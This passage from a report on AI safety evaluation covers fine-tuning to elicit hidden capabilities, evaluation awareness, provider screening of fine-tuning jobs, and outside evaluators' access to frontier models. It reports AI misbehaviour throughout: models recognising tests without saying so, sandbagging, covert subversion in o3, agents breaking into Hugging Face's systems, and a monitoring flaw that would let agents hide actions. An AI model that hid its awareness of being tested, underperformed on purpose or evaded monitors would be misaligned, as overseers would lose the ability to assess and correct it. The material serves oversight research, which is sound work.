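Short elicitation runs may be safer than long ones. Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs by stopping earlier, while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that in one model, early stopping seems only to have suppressed the problem.

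The misbehaviour probably reveals something about the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The original model therefore influences what the training brings out. But what the misbehaviour reveals is closer to a capability than a propensity. Llama-3.3-70B could evidently produce misaligned answers, yet it gave none in the test until someone trained it on bad financial data.

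Training can also weaken the tendency an evaluator wants to study. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model trained to behave badly received a misalignment score of 95 for its answer to an image question. After further training on harmless data, its answer scored 55. An evaluator who had used that harmless training to teach the model a new answer format would have underestimated how misaligned the model originally was.

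Apparent fixes for misalignment need the same scrutiny. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes one apparent recovery largely to a difference in response length between the datasets. A few good examples had at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but the quick recovery disappeared when the experimenters corrected for length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes work on three methods that developers use to reduce misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in response to particular triggers.

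Evaluators have three main controls for these problems. A matched benign fine-tune uses the same starting model and training settings, and examples of the same number, length and format, but leaves out the content under study. Pairs of datasets that train a model in opposite directions, like those of Højmark and colleagues, cancel effects that both datasets share. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

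In an invented example, a model lies in 4 per cent of test conversations. An evaluator trains five copies on documents about what the grader rewards and five on harmless documents of the same kind, and gets these rates of lying:

| Documents | Five training runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| About the grader | 14%, 22%, 31%, 18%, 25% | 22% |
| Harmless | 12%, 9%, 17%, 11%, 16% | 13% |

Training on the documents about the grader seems to add 18 points when the result is compared with the original model, but only 9 when it is compared with models trained on the harmless documents, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8. An evaluator who trained only one copy of each kind could have found anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 22.

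### Evaluation awareness

All these methods still end with a behavioural test, which the model may recognise as a test. This evaluation awareness is already common enough to stop some assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model had so often talked about being tested.

Awareness of oversight doesn't always make a model look better in tests than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that did better on them tended to do better in real use too.

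This awareness seems to come partly from training, though the stage responsible may vary. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn said that, as he understood it, the awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment training, while in one OpenAI model it looked more like a result of capability training. Højmark and colleagues later ran their honesty test on that OpenAI model, the late o3 checkpoint, so the same RL run may have made it both better at noticing tests and more responsive to graders. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

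Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it, which can be misleading. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, recognised 12.5 per cent. (The 80 per cent that IAPS cites for Opus 4.6 presumably comes from a different measurement.) But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5, so it would have seemed less aware if judged only by its remarks.

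In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to build a model that recognises tests without mentioning them. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them. Qwen learned to add the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. They used another AI model to edit out that reasoning, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

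The model's remarks about tests became rarer, but the symbol remained. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original model's reasoning remarked that the question looked like a test in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for the trained model. The trained model still added the symbol to 99.9 per cent of its answers. Training a model to stop talking about tests can therefore leave it able to recognise them.

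The symbol is an imperfect label, partly because its training examples came from benchmarks and ordinary conversations that the researchers selected. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the symbol to only 5 per cent of answers. The rate rose to 94.3 per cent when the prompt identified the request as an evaluation. The model also used the symbol in 14.8 per cent of ordinary conversations. The model seems to recognise exam-style questions far better than realistic safety tests.

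Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the model's internal activations when it would add the symbol. None of their methods, including ten linear probes, did so reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports more encouraging evidence that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. But those probes only had to detect the type of prompt. Donnelly and colleagues needed to detect whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test, which is harder and matters more to an evaluator.

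Other researchers have used fine-tuned models to test ways of reducing the effects of a model's awareness that it is being tested. As Donnelly and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering the model, by pushing its activations towards those it has in ordinary use, made it add fewer hints. This is evidence that steering can make a model act less as if it were in a test, at least when the behaviour is a harmless habit that researchers trained into it. If training makes a model mention tests less often, its developer could run the checkpoints from before and after that training on the same safety tests, with and without steering. A large change in the later checkpoint's behaviour under steering would suggest that it still recognises the tests.

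## Fine-tuning deployed models through commercial services

Independent researchers don't have the weights of closed models, so they usually run these tests through a hosted fine-tuning service. AI companies sell these services mainly to businesses that want a model to write in a house style or sort documents by their own rules. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on its own computers, and the customer sends questions to that version. METR's work on GPT-4 and Chapman's chess experiments on GPT-3.5 both depended on OpenAI's service.

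### What a customer can do

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples, each a conversation that includes the answer the model should give. The customer picks a model and can set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment), and a multiplier for the learning rate. In a sample job in the guide, ten epochs took about 15 minutes. The customer gets a name for the tuned model, training statistics, and the checkpoints from the last three epochs.

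OpenAI suggests starting with 50 examples and rethinking the task if they have no effect. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to a similar service that also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that ten examples are too few to change a model's answers noticeably. That advice is for ordinary business tasks, but Roger found that ten examples can be enough to undo refusal training.

An evaluator could use a service like this to carry out most of the spreadsheet run described earlier, as well as a persistence test. If the service offers several sizes of the same model, the smaller ones can act as the weaker-model control. Because the fine-tuning starts from the version that customers get, a high score is direct evidence of what a paying customer could achieve.

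Both companies also let customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. An evaluator can therefore lock a harmless skill in one job, then run a second job to test whether the planned fine-tuning recipe unlocks it.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

The provider decides most of what happens during training. Microsoft discloses that it uses LoRA but doesn't let customers choose the rank. It multiplies the customer's learning-rate setting by the rate used in the model's pretraining, which outsiders don't know. The customer therefore can't tell how far each example moves the weights.

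The step size can matter a lot. In the two-mode model, sixteen demonstrations with a step size of 0.5 made about half the answers competent. With a step size of 0.05, only about one answer in 490 would be competent, so an evaluator who read a hundred answers would probably see no change.

A provider might also interfere with the training to protect its safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) mentions proposed defences that add safety examples to the customer's data, remove some of that data, or steer the model's activations. If the model still refused after training, the customer couldn't easily tell whether such a defence was responsible.

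The training statistics give some help in interpreting a low score. If the loss on validation examples never fell, the training had little useful effect, and the score reflects the fine-tuning job more than the model. Recovering a deliberately locked skill is a better check because it shows that the settings can work. But the same service would have locked and unlocked the skill, probably with small added weights both times. A refusal that the developer trained in over a much longer run might be harder to remove.

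### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI gives this timetable:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

The timetable has no exception for safety researchers. However, it covers only the self-serve platform, so OpenAI could still make private arrangements, as it does with some institutes and auditors. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, OpenAI also gave several academics access to GPT-4 fine-tuning in 2023.

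The models that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning in August 2026 all dated from 2025 or earlier. Its *Model optimization* guide listed three sizes of GPT-4.1 for SFT and DPO, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for RL. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company had scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 to shut down on 23 October, along with their fine-tuned versions. Losing o4-mini would leave the platform with no reasoning model and no RL.

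Fine-tuned models become unavailable when their base models are shut down, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A researcher who fine-tuned one of these on the last permitted day would have about a week to test it. After the shutdown, nobody could check the result on the same model unless OpenAI agreed to keep it running on dedicated capacity, which it says may be possible in some cases.

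In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation to developers that its newer models are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses for fine-tuning. This is a sensible commercial reason, but it addresses only part of why evaluators fine-tune models. A model that follows instructions better is less likely to lose marks for a wrong answer format, but it could still refuse or sandbag.

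### What other hosts offer

Microsoft is keeping some of the same models available for longer. In June 2026, it promised existing customers that they could fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, fine-tuning was due to end when the original models retired in October 2026. A researcher who first looked for a service in November 2026 would therefore have been too late to fine-tune these models at either company.

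Microsoft has also offered one newer model, GPT-5, for RL only. It had the model in private preview in the spring and announced "gated" general availability at the end of May, which presumably means customers have to apply. An evaluator who gets access could test a more recent reasoning model than OpenAI's own platform offered. However, RL alone can stall on a well-hidden skill, as described earlier.

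In May 2026, Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but he didn't list the versions. The Claude service that Egler and colleagues cite was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. An evaluator interested in the latest Claude or Gemini should check which versions are available before collecting demonstrations.

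### How providers screen fine-tuning jobs

Providers screen fine-tuning jobs because customers can remove a model's safeguards, intentionally or not. In 2025, Microsoft described an automatic check of the training data, which stops the job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. If the job goes ahead, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

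A provider's check on training data is likely to catch demonstrations meant for a test of dangerous biology or hacking. A check on the fine-tuned model can also skew the test's results. The better a run works at getting a model to help with something dangerous, the more likely the provider is to block the resulting model. The evaluator may then be able to score only the runs that didn't work, which would make the model look safer than it is.

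Customers have also complained about rejections of ordinary data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer writes that OpenAI refused a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that they repeated an earlier job with the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failed checks that the first had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organisation that had permission to change Microsoft's content filters on deployed models but still couldn't get its training data accepted.

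These are unverified reports from individual customers, so they don't show how often such problems occur, but any one of the problems would spoil a controlled comparison. The usual advice is to delete the flagged examples, but then the tuned model is no longer comparable with the others, as the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* objects. In an elicitation run, the deleted examples would also tend to be those closest to the dangerous task.

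An evaluator can train the model on a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as correcting mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. This works if the model underperforms on many kinds of tasks, but it could miss a model like Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges.

### Auditing agents

Simple checks can miss harmful fine-tuning jobs as well as reject harmless ones. Egler and colleagues assembled eight harmful fine-tuned models whose training data passed basic moderation. They then tried a more thorough check, in which an AI agent investigates each job before the customer can use the resulting model.

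The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, run code, and ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning. It could also run a test of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to patterns it had found in the training data. At the end, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each of the eight harmful models and of five harmless ones. The provider has to choose a score above which it treats a job as harmful, and a lower cut-off catches more harmful jobs but raises more false alarms. The table gives the share of harmful audits that the agent caught at three rates of false alarm:

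| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools, single agent | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent raised the alarm in 56.2 per cent of audits of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, or one mistake in 100 audits of harmless jobs. When Egler and colleagues raised the cut-off to avoid that mistake, detection fell to 6.2 per cent. The 100 audits covered only five harmless jobs, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different for real jobs, which vary much more.

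Even if the agent's true false alarm rate were 1 per cent, most of its flags would be wrong when harmful jobs are rare. If a provider received 10,000 jobs and ten were harmful, the agent would catch five or six of the ten and flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 95 per cent of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A person would have to review each flagged job. The agent could make that easier, since it often explained correctly how a harmful job worked, but Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still frequently evade it.

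Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. For example, a model trained on a language with little available text occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Because the agent judges what the tuned model will do, it may also flag a model that an evaluator has trained to show a dangerous skill, though none of the five harmless jobs was an elicitation run of this kind. Better screening could therefore make independent testing harder, unless the provider also has a way to approve researchers in advance.

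### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't train a closed model often use an open-weight one. They can choose the training method and rank, read the model's activations, and keep the exact weights so that others can repeat the experiment years later. If they use their own hardware, no provider screens their data, but they have to prevent misuse of the tuned model themselves. Those without the hardware can rent it or use a hosted service. In May 2026, Microsoft's service offered Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, among others.

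Open-weight models work well for studying methods, such as how many demonstrations it takes to unlock a password-locked model. They are much less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model has a skill or is hiding it, because that depends on data and training that the open-weight models don't share.

Results can differ widely even among open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it consistently, so results from those 12 would have been a poor basis for predicting GPT-4o's behavior. Similarly, fine-tuning overcame circuit breaking in the models Che and colleagues tested, but not in those Le and colleagues tested.

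Other findings are more consistent. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven of Le and colleagues' ordinary password-locked models, which came from several developers. This consistency makes the result more likely to hold for a closed model with a similar lock, but it is not evidence that the closed model has such a lock.

If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is enough to get an open-weight model to write working attack software, a stronger closed model could probably learn to do the same. If the open-weight model fails, that is weak evidence that the closed model would fail too, because the closed model may have skills that the open one lacks.

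An older closed model may be a better stand-in than an open-weight model for its developer's newest one, because the two probably share some data and training methods. A researcher could fine-tune GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models with the same recipe, then check whether the open-weight results predict the GPT-4.1 result. If they do, researchers would have some reason to trust similar predictions about newer closed models. After 6 January 2027, researchers won't be able to start this comparison on OpenAI's platform.

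## What access appointed evaluators need and get

Developers invite some evaluators to test their models and negotiate with them what they may see and do, so these evaluators don't depend on a commercial service. Such appointed evaluators include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They often work with models and documents that no customer sees. It is much harder to establish whether they may train the models.

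### What evaluators ask for

The UK AI Security Institute says it needs developers to provide the helpful-only version of a model as well as the version planned for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

The institute can use the helpful-only version and fine-tuning to look for the most the model can do, then use the release version to measure how much of that the safeguards block.

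The institute also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, the results of the developer's own tests, and enough time to work. It suggests that developers guarantee not to log its test questions. It would retest a released model if the developer opened a fine-tuning API, because users might then elicit new capabilities.

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, thought it would need to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

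Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduces a joint paper from the same year, in which Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which means sending a model prompts and reading its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, draw on that paper and others to explain the limits of black-box access. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the tester uses. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, as in a password-locked model.

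Apollo Research's more recent case for deeper access rests on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post from May, describes an experiment in which Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when Apollo removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when it inserted such remarks. Testers with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

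Apollo asks for at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. It also wants outside evaluators to get any steering tool that the developer uses to make a model less aware that it is being tested. But its post gives no example of an experiment that needed fine-tuning. The better evidence for fine-tuning access comes from the locked models described earlier, where training often recovered skills that other methods had missed.

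Apollo Research accepts that outside evaluators have less context than the developer's staff. In a separate piece, it argues that these evaluators can still examine material too sensitive to publish and report only their conclusion, and that one organisation can build expertise in detecting scheming by working with several developers. It thinks this would work only if such reviews became normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement a company's own safety work and do not replace it.

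OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines strong elicitation by the tools, scaffolding and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and doesn't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI has some good evidence for this emphasis. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising.

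This definition seems about right for human-bounding elicitation of a model that no outsider can train. It is less adequate for a model that might be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which Apollo tested after telling it that high scores might lead to the removal of its capabilities. The model still answered every question correctly on two tests of this kind, though in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested. Fine-tuning could not have raised these perfect scores. Evaluators need it for tasks on which the model does badly.

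### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three depths. Their black-box category includes the helpful-only version of the model, the raw chain of thought, checkpoints from different stages of training, and the ability to turn off the classifiers that screen prompts. An evaluator with all of these may still be unable to change the model.

Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, without a filter that rejects examples. It also includes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. If a model gives the correct one-token answer with probability 0.0001, 1,000 samples would probably miss it, but a single request for log-probabilities returns −9.2 for that token, the natural logarithm of 0.0001. This works much less well for long answers, because there may be thousands of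 competent ways to write one and the evaluator can't check them all.

White-box access lets the evaluator read and change activations, read gradients, and fine-tune with a custom loss function. With a fixed loss, for example, an evaluator may be unable to exclude the empty reasoning section of a demonstration from the loss. Fine-tuning could then train the model to stop reasoning before the evaluator tests it.

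Applied to a capability test, these categories support claims of different strength:

| Access | Claim about a low score | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | We couldn't get the model to do this with prompts and tools | Whether training would bring the skill out |
| Grey-box | It also scored low after standard fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Whether a different training method would work |
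| White-box | It also scored low under several training methods and direct changes to its activations | Whether someone with more time, data or skill would succeed |

Some claims can't be tested without fine-tuning. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology knowledge from a model and claims that a thief with a copy of the weights and 128 training examples couldn't restore it. In the tampering experiments described earlier, prompts barely worked against one method of removing knowledge, while the best tampering attack restored most of it. Even after a year of work, a black-box tester would have no direct evidence about the developer's claim, because the claim is about what training does to the model.

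The developer might answer that the claim is unnecessary because nobody outside the company can train the model. The developer's safety argument then depends on keeping the weights from being stolen, and evaluators should ask for evidence about how well they are protected.

Evaluators are limited by the depth of their access, how much they learn about the model, and how long the evaluation lasts. Charnock and colleagues grade all three. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Collecting good demonstrations can take longer than that, so a team with five days of fine-tuning access would have to prepare its training data beforehand and rehearse the run on an older model.

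More time can also reverse a result. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the center built an attack that worked about half the time.

The taxonomy combines depth, information and time into three levels. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, for minor updates. They suggest the middle level, which includes fine-tuning, for models with significant jumps in capability. The highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. A developer won't always know beforehand which level applies, since the evaluation is partly meant to find jumps in capability.

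### What developers have granted

Developers and evaluators rarely say in public documents that fine-tuning access was refused. In one early example, Google DeepMind gave outside testers access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra with its safety training and filters in place, and did not let them fine-tune it. More often, a developer or evaluator lists the access testers had and doesn't mention fine-tuning.

The UK AI Security Institute got part of what it asks for when it tested safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI provided internal policy documents, access to the chain of thought, and model variants with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning. The institute wrote more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

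For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought, and received a guide to OpenAI's Codex scaffolding and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's list of what it received does not include fine-tuning, and all the model access on it would count as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the work before publication.

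Four developers had given METR similar access earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each shared its most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. This let METR examine models before the public could use them, but its description of the access does not mention training them.

In October 2026, Anthropic went considerably further, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they contain. METR doesn't get access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

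METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors bank regulators station permanently inside large banks.

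Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports whether METR may train Claude. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 for some of its own dangerous-capability tests in 2024, so if METR's access matches that of the risk assessment teams, it may well include training. The ban on seeing the architecture wouldn't prevent this, because METR could upload demonstrations to an internal tool without knowing how the network is built. METR would have more trouble deciding which layers to train or interpreting activations.

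OpenAI had meanwhile tested a more restricted arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers were auditing software around the models, so the lack of any reported training access is unsurprising.

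On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. The terms below come mainly from thezvi, who quotes them at length:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, training records and some staff, for four months |
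| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Answers sampled from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, evaluations, results and some staff, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internal workings | Internal models and systems |

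None of these terms explicitly lets an evaluator train a model. METR may design its own "elicitation experiments", a phrase that could cover fine-tuning, but sampling is the only use of the checkpoints it is expressly allowed. Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need for independent testing, which would include training only if read generously.

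The difference matters for at least two of the claims Apollo will assess. One is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Apollo can look for subversion before and after a stage of RL and see which answers earned rewards. If subversion increased, Apollo would want to know whether a particular set of training tasks caused the increase. The most direct test is to repeat that stage from the same checkpoint without those tasks, which requires permission to train.

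Another claim is that strong evaluations don't bring out subversion. A model that behaves well under every prompt might still misbehave after a short fine-tuning run. This result would be hard to interpret as evidence of the original model's propensity, for the reasons given earlier, but with matched controls it could show how easily the good behaviour breaks down. The public version of the claim should therefore state whether the evaluations included any training.

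Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked for more access in October. It wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have roughly the access of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code. With training code, a suitable checkpoint and enough computing power, an evaluator could run its own fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI acknowledged that the project was narrower than METR had proposed.

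Critics also compared the agreements with a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

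Apollo has been fairly open about the limits of its project. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains that Apollo can publish its conclusions, while OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence. Apollo may also say how redactions affect its conclusions, which would be especially valuable for a fine-tuning result. If OpenAI removed the number of demonstrations and the training settings, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score came from a serious attempt to elicit the capability.

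### Developers' objections and the price of the answers

A developer has several reasons to refuse deeper access, and they apply unequally to fine-tuning.

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy. This risk is a stronger reason to withhold activations and gradients than to withhold basic fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used such access to recover parts of a model, and note that even log-probabilities can reveal the width of a model's internal layers. Fine-tuning through an API, which commercial services already offer, keeps the weights on the developer's computers.

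Trade secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator who has worked inside several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared such leaks. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

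The tuned copy is itself dangerous, because a model that an evaluator has trained to write attack software is more useful to a criminal than the one the developer plans to release. The same is true of the demonstrations used to train it and any notes about which approach worked. This seems the best objection to giving evaluators unfiltered fine-tuning, and the most specific to it. Finally, someone at the company has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, probably during the busy weeks before a release.

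Evaluators can reduce some of these risks themselves. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who has access to it (METR, 2026). But in August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents as a reason to keep a dangerous tuned copy on its own computers.

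In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends demonstrations and training settings to the developer, who uses them to train a copy of the model. The evaluator then sends test questions to that copy through an API. The weights never leave the company, and the developer can delete the copy on an agreed date.

This makes the evaluator depend on the developer to run the job as requested, so a low score is as hard to interpret as one from a commercial service. Training statistics and a trial run on a locked copy would help too, but neither would expose a developer that treated the real job differently. Deleting the copy also prevents anyone from repeating the test later, so keeping an encrypted version for a fixed period would be better.

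The developer also sees the evaluator's material, and if that includes the test questions, it could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both sides need protection for this reason. An evaluator can keep its test questions out of the training job, but it still has to send them to the tuned copy, and the training demonstrations alone may reveal what the test is about.

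Confidential computing could in principle protect both sides. It uses a processor with a sealed area of memory, called a secure enclave, that the owner of the machine can't read. For a fine-tuning test it might work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that trains the model, runs the test and releases only the score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
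3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its demonstrations and test questions.
4. The program runs, reports the score and erases everything else.

The evaluator would no longer have to trust the developer with its questions or rely on it to run the agreed program. It would instead have to trust the maker of the processor, and it would still need evidence that the developer had supplied the right weights. A fingerprint of the weights helps only if the developer uses the same fingerprint for the model it deploys. A sealed run also hides the failed answers that an evaluator most needs to read. If the program released those answers, the developer would want to inspect them first.

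These tools aren't ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say the tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

On-site work avoids much of this setup. In the July pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company-issued devices that never left the building. The researchers could explore and change direction, which a fixed program doesn't allow. But the developer can see what on-site researchers do, controls their equipment, and decides how long they stay.

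Outside investigators can have very little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that month, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Six days would be very little for a fine-tuning study that started from scratch. The evidence also tends to stay within the company. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring pilot, while the public got a broad, redacted summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redacted material.

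Dividing the work among several people limits how much any one of them can leak or misuse. One evaluator might write the demonstrations, an engineer at the company might run the training, and a second evaluator might test the tuned copy from an account that expires after a week. Charnock and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, along with keeping logs of who opened which files and having a single contact at the company to save staff time. But then nobody may see the whole experiment. The person who reads the failed answers might notice that the demonstrations had the wrong format, but have no authority to change them. At least one outside evaluator should be able to see every stage, even if that person can't copy anything.

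For an ordinary capability test, it seems most practical at present for the developer to do the training with an outside evaluator on site. The developer keeps the weights, and the evaluator can watch the training run, examine failures and ask for another attempt. This arrangement is much less reassuring when the test is meant to check whether the developer is hiding something.

### What the rules require

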